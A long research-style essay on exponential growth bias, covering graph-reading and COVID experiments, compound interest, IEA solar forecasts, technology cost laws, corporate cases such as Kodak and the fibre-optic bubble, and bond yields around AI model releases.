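A typical mistake was to read a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 as 500. On a logarithmic scale that point is about 316, because going from 100 to 316 and from 316 to 1,000 both multiply the number by about 3.16. More than half of the students with the logarithmic scale also thought that equal rises on the graph meant equal increases in number. People who make these mistakes miss the acceleration that the graph is supposed to show. Training doesn't necessarily help either. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite research in which professional ecologists also interpreted graphs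 more accurately with linear axes.

Students did better with the logarithmic scale when they had to look ahead. The Czech outbreak had started later than the Spanish one but was growing in the same way. Many students who saw the linear graph thought it would turn out like Finland's small outbreak. The researchers drew the Czech outbreak to continue like Spain's, though a real outbreak that had looked like Spain's so far might not. When the students estimated the number of Czech cases on day 10, those with the linear scale guessed too low and those with the logarithmic scale too high. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues think that an overestimate is often the safer error in an epidemic, but the previous section's calculations show that this depends on the cost of an unnecessary response.

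Students did better after a two-slide lesson. With the logarithmic scale, the computer scientists improved from 35% to 89% on the question about one day's cases, while the language students improved only from 50% to 58%. With the linear scale, the average estimate for day 10 rose from 414 to 615 among the computer scientists and from 282 to 406 among the language students; the correct answer was 640. No comparison group answered the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions a second time.

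### Correcting the estimate and changing opinions

If people oppose early measures because they underestimate growth, correcting the underestimate should increase support. Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested this in three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020 (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants took part through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small tasks.

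In study 1, participants guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7% (p < 0.0001). Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, although their guesses for the first three days were higher. So they thought that the number was rising slowly, not that there were few cases. The study tested what people knew from the news as well as how they think about growth, since anyone who had followed the figures closely would not have needed to guess.

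Study 2 added a short instruction for half of the participants. These participants were told that many people wrongly imagine the cases rising at a steady pace, and that the number was actually doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the real curve more closely than the other participants' did (p = 0.001 for the curvature), and they were more supportive of social distancing (p = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about two of every hundred studies). But besides correcting how they thought about growth, the instruction gave them an alarming fact that the other participants didn't receive.

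In Study 3, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, and then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first wrote down estimates for four dates in between, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other group's (p < 0.0001), and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). A statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the stronger support (p = 0.011). Since both groups had the same facts, this study is the best evidence of the three that the arithmetic itself affects opinion.

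Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated study 3 in November 2020 with political science students in Germany, most of them in their first semester. By then the students had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months, and most had recently studied mathematics at school. They read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number for 9 April. Of the 124 students in the analysis, 61 also received advice to double the number every three days and space to write down the intermediate steps. Their average estimate was 142% higher than the other students' average, so months of hearing the phrase "exponential growth" had evidently not taught the students to calculate it.

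The advice affected opinions less consistently than in the original study. Students who received it rated restrictions on social contact about 0.8 points higher on a 10-point scale (p = 0.037 in one test and 0.013 in another). Their ratings of restaurant closures, compulsory masks and part-remote schooling were not significantly different. If the four ratings were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 in nearly a fifth of such studies. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that everyone understands how restricting contact slows a virus, and that masks were already widely accepted. That is plausible, but the study also had too few students to reliably detect small effects on the other measures.

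They also found a problem in the original data. In the American study, the estimates varied as widely at the first intermediate step as at the last, although differences between people should grow with every doubling. They think 10–15% of the participants may have misread the questions or clicked at random. Random answers do not cancel out, because a guess can be far too high but can't fall below zero. The students' data did not show this pattern but still produced a similar effect on the estimates, which makes that part of the result more credible.

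The "correct" answer to the German question was 1.6 million, which is five more doublings from 50,000. The United States had confirmed fewer than 500,000 cases by 9 April because the growth had slowed. A student who answered 450,000 would have been close to what happened, but the experiment would have counted the answer as a large underestimate. Experiments of this kind measure whether people can follow a rule, which isn't the same as forecasting well.

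Before the pandemic, researchers had mostly found that instruction did little to correct the bias. Lammers and colleagues think their short instructions worked because the pandemic threatened people personally and was constantly in the news. They cite Keren (1983), which suggests that living through hyperinflation made Israelis more receptive to help with judging exponential growth. If they are right, the bias will be hardest to correct while the quantity is still small and hardly affects anyone, which is when correcting it would be most useful.

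Better presentation doesn't always change opinions, either. *The Coronavirus Exponential* mentions a preliminary study by Sevi and colleagues, in which public support for confinement stayed the same however the researchers graphed the data. The overall evidence is thin. For *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), Berg, Lungu and colleagues searched five databases for studies of the bias in connection with infectious disease. By February 2022, they had found about a dozen that met their criteria, which they considered too different from one another to combine statistically.

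All of these studies measured what people said they supported, minutes after an exercise about growth. People can support a lockdown in a questionnaire without giving anything up, so their answers do not count as an early response. Evidence about what people do with their own money is more useful for this question.

### Borrowing and saving

Compound interest is the form of exponential growth that most adults have to deal with. Saving for retirement resembles responding early to a technology trend, because savers give up money decades before the balance looks large. At 7% a year, $100 grows to about $1,497 in 40 years. Someone who simply adds $7 for each year expects $380, and so has less reason to save. The same mistake makes borrowing look cheaper than it is. A loan of $1,000 at 20% a year with no repayments grows to about $6,190 in ten years, but adding $200 a year gives only $3,000.

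Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential growth bias and household finance*, found that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, as predicted, even after controlling for many other household characteristics. But the bias was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. Almenberg and Gerdes (2012) found that the bias is correlated with poor financial literacy in general, so people who have it may also make other mistakes that leave them in debt.

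Some people also understand compound interest but still put off saving because they give too much weight to the present, which economists call "present bias". Goda, Levy and colleagues measured both this bias and the tendency to misjudge exponential growth in *Predicting retirement savings using survey measures of exponential-growth bias and present bias* (2019). The distinction matters for any exponential trend, because a better graph may help people who misjudge the growth but will do little for those who procrastinate.

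One remedy is to do the calculation for people. In *What will my account really be worth?* (2014), Goda, Manchester and Sojourner tested experimentally how projections of retirement income affect saving. Jäckle and Ettensperger cite the experiment among the evidence that targeted help can improve both people's estimates and the decisions based on them. A projection may also remind people to save, so a change in behaviour after receiving one does not prove that they had misjudged the growth before.

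Savers have an easier task than people who follow a technology, because the bank states the interest rate on a fixed-rate account and must pay it. People who follow a technology have to estimate the growth rate from noisy measurements and then judge whether it will last. None of the experiments described here posed that problem for a technology. They show that people misjudge growth even when they know the rate. When people also have to infer the rate, they may guess low for the same reasons or because they rightly doubt that the growth will continue, and the guess alone isn't enough to tell which.

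## Published forecasts of solar power and other technologies

Professional forecasters have data, software and months to work out an answer, so if exponential growth still surprises them, poor mental arithmetic can't be the reason. Solar power is the best-documented test, because the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published projections of it since 2002. The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* also influences other forecasts. According to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, researchers often use IEA scenarios to calibrate the scenarios that inform the UN's climate panel.

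### Flat lines from a rising start

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, has updated the same graph for years. A thick line shows how much solar capacity the world added each year, and thin lines show what the IEA projected in each edition of the Outlook. The thick line climbs steeply, while each thin line starts near the latest actual figure and then stays roughly level or dips. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes Hoekstra's complaint that since 2002 the Outlook "has assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

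The table shows the main scenario in four editions, with capacity in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW, but solar panels reach full capacity only in strong sunlight.

| Edition | Additions at about that time | Projected additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | 27.4 GW in 2011 | At most 26 GW a year on average for 23 years | 40 GW in 2014, 97 GW in 2017 |
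| 2015 | 55–60 GW expected for 2015 | Below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | 97 GW in 2017 | About 100 GW a year for two decades | Over 600 GW in 2025 |
| 2025 | Over 600 GW in 2025 | About 650 GW a year by 2035 | Not yet known |

The agency's critics and the solar trade press reported most of these projections: RenewEconomy's *IEA misses the point on solar* for the early 2010s, pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* for 2015 and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* for 2025. The actual figures for 2014 and 2017 come from the IEA's own *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* (2019). Some projections showed additions falling sharply. Energi og Klima's *Will IEA and governments be the last to discover solar PV revolution?* describes one in which additions passed 40 GW in 2014 and then averaged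 less than 26 GW a year for 23 years.

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, whose *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* is the source for the 2018 edition, found the flat projections of annual installations hard to reconcile with what the industry knew about costs. The price of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubled. The world had about 400 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would multiply that by six, or about 2.6 doublings, which would cut the cost roughly in half. It is odd to project that annual sales will stay flat while the price halves.

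The agency sometimes projected exponential growth, but at too low a rate. In the 2011 edition, it projected that solar output would rise from 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2009 to 740 TWh in 2035, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). That is growth of 15% a year, or a doubling about every five years. Installed capacity actually grew tenfold between 2010 and 2017, doubling about every 2.1 years. In 2025 alone, solar output rose by 600 TWh.

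The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were far too low. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland found this in a peer-reviewed study of every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022, and they summarise the study in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The LUT researchers have a position to defend, since their own scenarios run almost entirely on renewables, but the policy scholar Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, read the same data and agreed on both points. The agency's methods worked for world energy demand, which has grown in nearly a straight line, but failed for solar power, which kept doubling.

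### Scenario or forecast?

According to Hoekstra in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), the IEA says that the Outlook doesn't make forecasts. Its main scenario shows what would happen if governments kept their current policies and added no new ones. Governments did add new ones, so a gap between the scenario and the outcome isn't necessarily an error. This defence is reasonable in principle, but the agency has also advertised the Outlook as the world's "most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections". Pielke accepts that scenarios aren't predictions but argues that they have to be plausible to be useful.

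Cautious policy assumptions do not seem to be the whole explanation, because Pielke finds that actual solar additions also far exceeded the agency's ambitious scenarios. These scenarios start from a goal such as the Paris Agreement and work out what would achieve it. According to the LUT researchers in pv magazine, additions in the 2022 scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050 peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, while actual additions were 593 GW in 2024. The world was within a tenth of that peak 16 years early, without having adopted the policies that the scenario assumed.

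The agency also publishes short-term reports that it does call forecasts. In 2020 it expected the world to add 167 GW of renewable capacity that year, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. The actual figure was about 280 GW. In May 2021 the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% from six months earlier, according to Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*. The pandemic made 2020 unusually hard to forecast, and Chinese developers were rushing to finish projects before subsidies ended. Still, these forecasts were too low, as the scenarios were, and the agency can't attribute that to a ban on assuming new policies.

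### The slowdown of 2025

In October 2025 the agency cut its forecast for renewable growth between 2025 and 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW. Solar accounted for more than 70% of the reduction. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* attributes the cut mostly to policy changes in China and the United States. The agency now expected additions of nearly 600 GW in 2025, a slight slowdown until 2028, and nearly 700 GW in 2030. This forecast would be another nearly flat line on Hoekstra's graph.

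PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) reports that the world added more than 600 GW of solar capacity in 2025. It also says that total capacity grew by about 12%, to 2.8 TW. But adding 600 GW to 2.2 TW is growth of 27%, so the 12% presumably refers to annual additions. Growth of 12% in annual additions doesn't fit LUT's figure of 593 GW for 2024 either, because sources count capacity differently. China installed more than half of the new capacity. Developers there hurried to finish projects before auctions replaced fixed tariffs in the middle of the year, and construction then slowed.

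Annual additions had grown by about 25% a year since 2010, so growth of 12% is a real slowdown, and cautious forecasts may finally be right. If additions now stay at 600 GW a year, total capacity will grow linearly, and its next doubling will take almost five years.

Even if annual additions level off at 600 GW, the earlier projections that they would level off at 26 GW, and then at 100 GW, were wrong. Someone who in 2018 had extended the 25% growth trend from the 97 GW added in 2017 would have predicted about 580 GW for 2025. That prediction is close partly by luck, but the flat projection was too low by a factor of six.

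The same rule gives annual additions of about 5,600 GW in 2035, twice the world's total solar capacity at the end of 2025. The IEA's figure for 2035 is 650 GW, and the LUT researchers think annual additions may reach 3,000 GW during the 2030s. As with the S-curves discussed earlier, the data so far don't show where growth will level off. A forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, so it is more useful to look at how large the errors were before then.

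### Forecasting from the trend alone

Extending a trend can be a disciplined method if the forecaster fixes the rule in advance and tests it on many technologies. The two best-known rules predict costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. If *x* is cumulative production, Wright's law is

cost = *a* × *x*^(−*w*).

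A fall of 20% per doubling corresponds to a *w* of about 0.32. The general form of Moore's law has cost falling by a constant percentage every year instead:

cost = *b* × e^(−*mt*).

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

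The two laws perform similarly because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production *x* grows at a steady rate *g*, then time is proportional to the logarithm of *x*, and substituting this into Moore's law gives Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. For solar power, a cost that falls 10% a year while production doubles every 2.1 years falls 20% per doubling.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If solar additions stay at 600 GW a year, Moore's law still predicts that costs will fall by 10% a year, while Wright's law, assuming a 20% drop for each doubling of cumulative production, predicts a fall of less than 5% a year. Until production growth changes, using both laws offers little protection against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was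 wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

How wrong such a forecast is likely to be depends on how far ahead it looks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on the last *m* yearly changes, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

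τ + τ²/*m*.

The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/*m* term comes from estimating the trend with limited data, since a small mistake in the slope produces a larger error the further ahead the forecast goes. With five yearly changes, the expression is 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of the expression, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years. Farmer and Lafond checked the pattern on more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, and it held up well once they allowed for shocks that persist from one year to the next.

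They then forecast the price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. Their formula implies a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a roughly two-in-three chance that the price will be between $0.05 and $0.42. They estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. An investor can use this range to see how much a plan depends on the trend.

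These rules have a slightly better record than a forecaster could have expected at the time. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their full records showed no significant fall in cost. A forecaster at the start of those records wouldn't have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining technologies, costs fell slightly less than predicted over horizons longer than about 11 years.

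In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' earlier forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from four models based on Wright's and Moore's laws. The models used only data from before each forecast. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the research centre CMCC. Meng, Way and colleagues caution that results for six related technologies over at most ten years can't show that models generally beat experts.

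Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A model that extrapolates from past data can't predict such a change.

Experts may do better when they rate a technology's characteristics than when they forecast its progress directly. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert et al. (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. They then used cost data from comparable technologies to convert these ratings into a rate of improvement. In tests on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%. This method is useful for technologies too new to have a trend.

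Forecasting from a trend still requires judgment. *The structure of technological learning* shows that for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, equally defensible versions of Wright's law produce very different projections from the same learning rate. For example, forecasters must choose whether to assume that production in one country lowers costs in another. Material shortages and physical limits on efficiency can also constrain trends (Gambhir, 2021).

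### Growth that did not come

Forecasters have been too cautious about solar power, but they have been too optimistic about nuclear power. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, as Farmer and Lafond note. The IEA's 2010 edition projected world nuclear capacity of 470 GW by the end of 2017, which the German broadcaster DW reports was more than 110 GW too high. According to Pielke, the agency's goal-based scenarios have included more nuclear output than was actually produced in every edition since 2010. He also notes that the 2006–2008 editions projected an enormous expansion of coal power. The agency had cut that projection substantially by 2010.

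Because of these errors, a government that planned its electricity supply around cheap nuclear plants would have faced bills three times as large as it expected and ended up with fewer plants than expected.

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that retrospective studies also find many expert forecasts inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside the predicted range too often. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviewed the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and judged the forecasts poor. The paper suggests that the magazine expected breakthroughs to come from new science. Integrated circuits, by contrast, gained their economic importance through decades of rapid, measurable improvement. If that is right, a forecaster looking for the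 next major technology should start with technologies that are already improving quickly, even if they are still too expensive for most uses.

Solar power was already getting cheaper in 1980, while nuclear costs rose over time in Farmer and Lafond's data. A forecaster in 1980 who trusted these trends would have been more optimistic about solar power than the experts were and more sceptical about nuclear power. This supports the use of trend rules, though two technologies are too few to prove that they work better than expert judgement.

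### Bias, incentive or definition

The 2018 edition allows a rough estimate of how much of the solar error came from the main scenario's policy assumptions. Actual additions in 2025 were about six times those in the main scenario. In the same edition's Sustainable Development Scenario, which assumed much more aggressive policies, annual additions by 2040 were about twice those in the main scenario. By the agency's own modelling, then, policy explains at most a factor of two, leaving a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, policy accounts for about two-fifths of the error. The true share could be larger if the model also underestimated the effect of policies.

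Exponential growth bias alone doesn't explain the rest, because a person who in 2017 had treated 25% growth as a straight line would have projected about 290 GW for 2025, nearly three times the agency's figure. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model contains arbitrary limits on how much solar and wind power a grid can take. In 1999, he and his colleagues found three layers of such limits in a US government model, and these held back wind power even with high carbon taxes. He hasn't shown that the IEA's model works the same way, and Hoekstra complains that outsiders can't inspect it.

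Incentives may also affect forecasts. Gambhir told Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts who predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room". The economist Claudia Kemfert told DW that she suspected political and economic reasons for the agency's treatment of renewables. The agency's high projections for nuclear power are consistent with her suspicion.

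But forecasters with very different incentives also underestimated the growth of solar power. Greenpeace, which had strong reason to be optimistic about solar, consistently forecast too little growth, as Carbon Brief shows. Firms that sell forecasts to investors did too. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, but PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the industry passed that level within about two years.

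The cost models of Meng and colleagues also underestimated progress, even though reputation and intuition played no part in them. Some of the error was therefore a surprise that no method then in use would have avoided. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining factor of three came from surprise, incentives or modelling choices. Groups with opposite interests all forecast too low, so the IEA's own incentives are unlikely to be the main cause. A more likely cause is the common assumption that growth stops without continued support, which became less true for solar power each time its price fell.

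## What firms and investors did

Firms and investors can lose all their money if they misjudge a trend, while a forecaster may lose some reputation. Unlike published forecasts, company histories and market prices also show when people committed money.

### The semiconductor roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled roughly every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. This was the original form of Moore's law, a trend that chipmakers themselves produce. From 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, brought chipmakers together with equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories to write a shared roadmap that scheduled this growth. The roadmap became international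 in the late 1990s and ended with the 2015 edition.

The semiconductor roadmap assumed that each generation of chips would have features about 30% smaller than the last, which would halve the area of each component. It set a target year for each generation, up to 15 years ahead, and listed what manufacturers would need by then to keep up with this trend, such as finer light sources and flatter wafers. Later editions marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in production.

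A machine that prints finer patterns is useless until other suppliers sell the matching chemicals and masks, so no supplier wants to spend first. With a common schedule, a lens maker could start work years before a customer ordered anything and expect the other suppliers to be ready at the same time. The whole industry responded early in this way with every generation.

The roadmap probably sped up a trend that was already 27 years old when the first edition appeared. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the pace the law predicted. The 1994 edition scheduled 180-nanometre chips for 2001 and 130-nanometre chips for 2004. Companies tried to beat the published dates, and both generations arrived two to three years early.

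Setting a schedule did not help the industry overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at more than 11 gigahertz in 2010. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising past about 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s, and ordinary processors still ran at 2 to 4 gigahertz in 2010. Chipmakers and their suppliers were largely predicting their own behaviour, so the industry's success is weak evidence that firms can foresee exponential trends in general.

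### Kodak and Polaroid

Kodak's managers saw digital photography coming, although the company is the standard example of one that missed an exponential trend. Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975. After Sony announced a filmless camera in 1981, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, studied whether electronic photography would displace film. According to his book *The Decision Loom* (2011), the study concluded that it eventually could, and that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. If anything, the ten-year estimate was too pessimistic, because film sales kept growing until about 2000.

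Kodak reportedly put about $5 billion into digital imaging research by the mid-1990s. In 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company, but it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

Some of the money went into protecting the film business. Kodak's Advantix camera system, launched in 1996, could show a digital preview of a picture but still recorded it on film. Film was far more profitable than anything digital, which helps explain a choice that looks foolish in hindsight. In a hypothetical example, a firm makes a profit of 60 cents on each dollar of film sales and 15 cents on each dollar of digital camera sales. If it replaces all its film sales with camera sales of the same value, it loses three-quarters of its profit. Each year it delays the switch, it keeps the higher profit.

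Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that Kodak's chemical expertise gave it little advantage in digital cameras. Kodak had few competitors in film because film was very hard to manufacture, but digital cameras used standard components that anyone could buy. Even a perfectly timed switch would have taken Kodak into a crowded market, which smartphones later shrank.

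Fujifilm faced the same collapse in film sales and survived, largely by finding profitable uses for its chemical expertise outside photography, such as making films for flat screens. Kodak had spun off its chemicals business in 1994 to concentrate on imaging. Fujifilm's survival doesn't prove that Kodak could have done the same, but it suggests that "When will digital replace film?" was too narrow a question.

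Polaroid, which made instant cameras and film, had a similar problem. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti reconstructed its decisions from interviews and company documents in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). By 1989, 42% of Polaroid's research spending went to digital imaging. By 1992 it had a prototype camera with 1.9 million pixels, when most competitors' cameras had about 480,000. But it didn't launch a digital camera until 1996, when dozens of firms were already competing.

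Tripsas and Gavetti attribute the delay to senior managers' beliefs about how the company made money. Polaroid sold cameras cheaply and earned its profit on film, and these managers kept asking where the film was in a digital product. They supported Helios, a medical imaging system that used film, even though it lost money. Polaroid had detected the trend and developed the technology, but its managers rejected a business with lower margins.

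Better forecasts would not have helped either company much. Kodak had roughly twice as long to prepare as Barabba's study predicted, and Polaroid's engineers were ahead of their competitors.

### Do firms that look ahead do better?

Writers choose famous failures for their endings, so these cases can't show how much foresight usually matters. *Cognition and Renewal* (2009), by J. P. Eggers and Sarah Kaplan, uses a broader sample to study when established communications firms entered the fibre-optics market. It measures chief executives' attention by analysing their letters to shareholders, and controls for the firms' existing capabilities. Firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid more attention to the new technology and the industry it affected, and later when they paid more attention to existing technologies.

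The letters may not have caused the timing, since a chief executive who has already approved a fibre-optics project has a good reason to mention the technology to shareholders. Early entry also didn't guarantee success, and many suppliers of fibre-optic equipment suffered badly when the telecom market collapsed in 2001.

In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum compared firms' preparedness in 2008 with their performance in 2015. They measured preparedness by comparing each firm's foresight practices with how much foresight it needed, given how complex and fast-changing its environment was. Well-prepared firms had 33% higher profitability than the average and 200% higher growth in market value.

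The study measured preparedness seven years before the results, so the link can't be explained by successful firms describing themselves as far-sighted afterwards. But a well-managed firm may have both a good foresight team and good products, and a profitable firm can more easily afford the team. The gap in market value is also too large to attribute to foresight practices without an experiment, and a few exceptional firms can dominate an average of this kind. The study also didn't test whether firms acted early on exponential trends in particular.

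### The internet traffic that did not come

In the late 1990s many telecom executives and investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came largely from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the biggest networks, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report. Traffic had grown roughly that fast for a short time around 1995 and 1996. The claim was hard to check afterwards because the government's backbone network, which had published traffic statistics, closed in 1995 and private carriers did not release their figures.

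Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, pieced together an estimate from the data they could find. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they concluded that traffic was doubling about once a year. The difference between the two doubling times is enormous:

| Years of growth | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 158 times | 4 times |
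| 3 | about 2,000 times | 8 times |
| 4 | about 25,000 times | 16 times |

Odlyzko later estimated that US backbone traffic grew from about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000. That is 13 to 23 times as much, close to the 16 times that annual doubling would give. Growth at the popularly claimed rate would have led to more than a thousand times the actual traffic.

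Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre for the traffic they expected, and equipment makers expanded to supply them. Better equipment multiplied the data each fibre could carry, which added to the surplus capacity. Press reports in 2001 put the share of fibre in use at only a few per cent. That figure overstates the waste, because adding spare fibres to an open trench costs little, but the financial losses were real. Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002, although accounting fraud contributed to WorldCom's collapse.

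Unlike the participants in Wagenaar's experiments, who underestimated exponential growth, the investors overestimated it. They expected exponential growth and acted on it early, but assumed that internet traffic doubled in less than a third of the time it actually took. A correct estimate was available in 1998, before much of the construction. Traffic kept growing and eventually used much of the fibre, but usually after the original owners had lost their money.

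### What interest rates should show

Market prices combine the decisions of many people who lose money if they are wrong. Stock prices are hard to interpret as a measure of beliefs about AI because a company can become more valuable without the economy changing much. Some economists therefore look at government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields rise when prices fall. The real interest rate is that return after inflation.

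Expecting either very fast growth or human extinction should raise long-term real interest rates, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. When people save less, borrowers have to offer them more. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

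r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one time to another. Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes the risk of not being alive to see it. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

Chow and colleagues discuss exceptions to the rule. If AI makes future incomes much more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, and rates could fall. Rates might also fail to rise if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with that of others, or if new products keep extra money as valuable as before. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates were higher where expected growth was higher. Their data include no growth near 30%.

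In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

A modest chance that AI will transform the world raises long-term bond yields only slightly. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that, before a 30-year bond repays, AI will have killed everyone or made everyone so rich that the repayment hardly matters. The bond is then worth 10% less, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by about 2.3 points. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of such an outcome, but they can't easily rule out that investors see a 10% chance of it, because many other things move yields by a third of a point.

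### Yields around AI model releases

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around the release of major AI models. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Isaiah Andrews said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he found the direction "very, very surprising".

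Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern. In one test they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around them. In another they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data backwards and forwards in time. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many maturities at once. "Good news" means the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer.

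| Releases and window | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, 15 trading days either side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30, 30 trading days either side | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Good news, 15 trading days either side | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Good news, 30 trading days either side | 0.040 | 0.120 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good news in the shorter window and weaker elsewhere. Yields showed no significant change around the 13 releases after which forecasters expected general AI later. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single release. When they dropped any three, its direction held, but it was not always statistically significant. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap, and Andrews and Farboodi have to assume that the effects of neighbouring releases add up.

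Taken at face value, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, had become less likely. In a simple model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. Investors would have had to start with an annual probability at least that high, which implies an almost 60% chance of an extreme outcome over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought this in 2022, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

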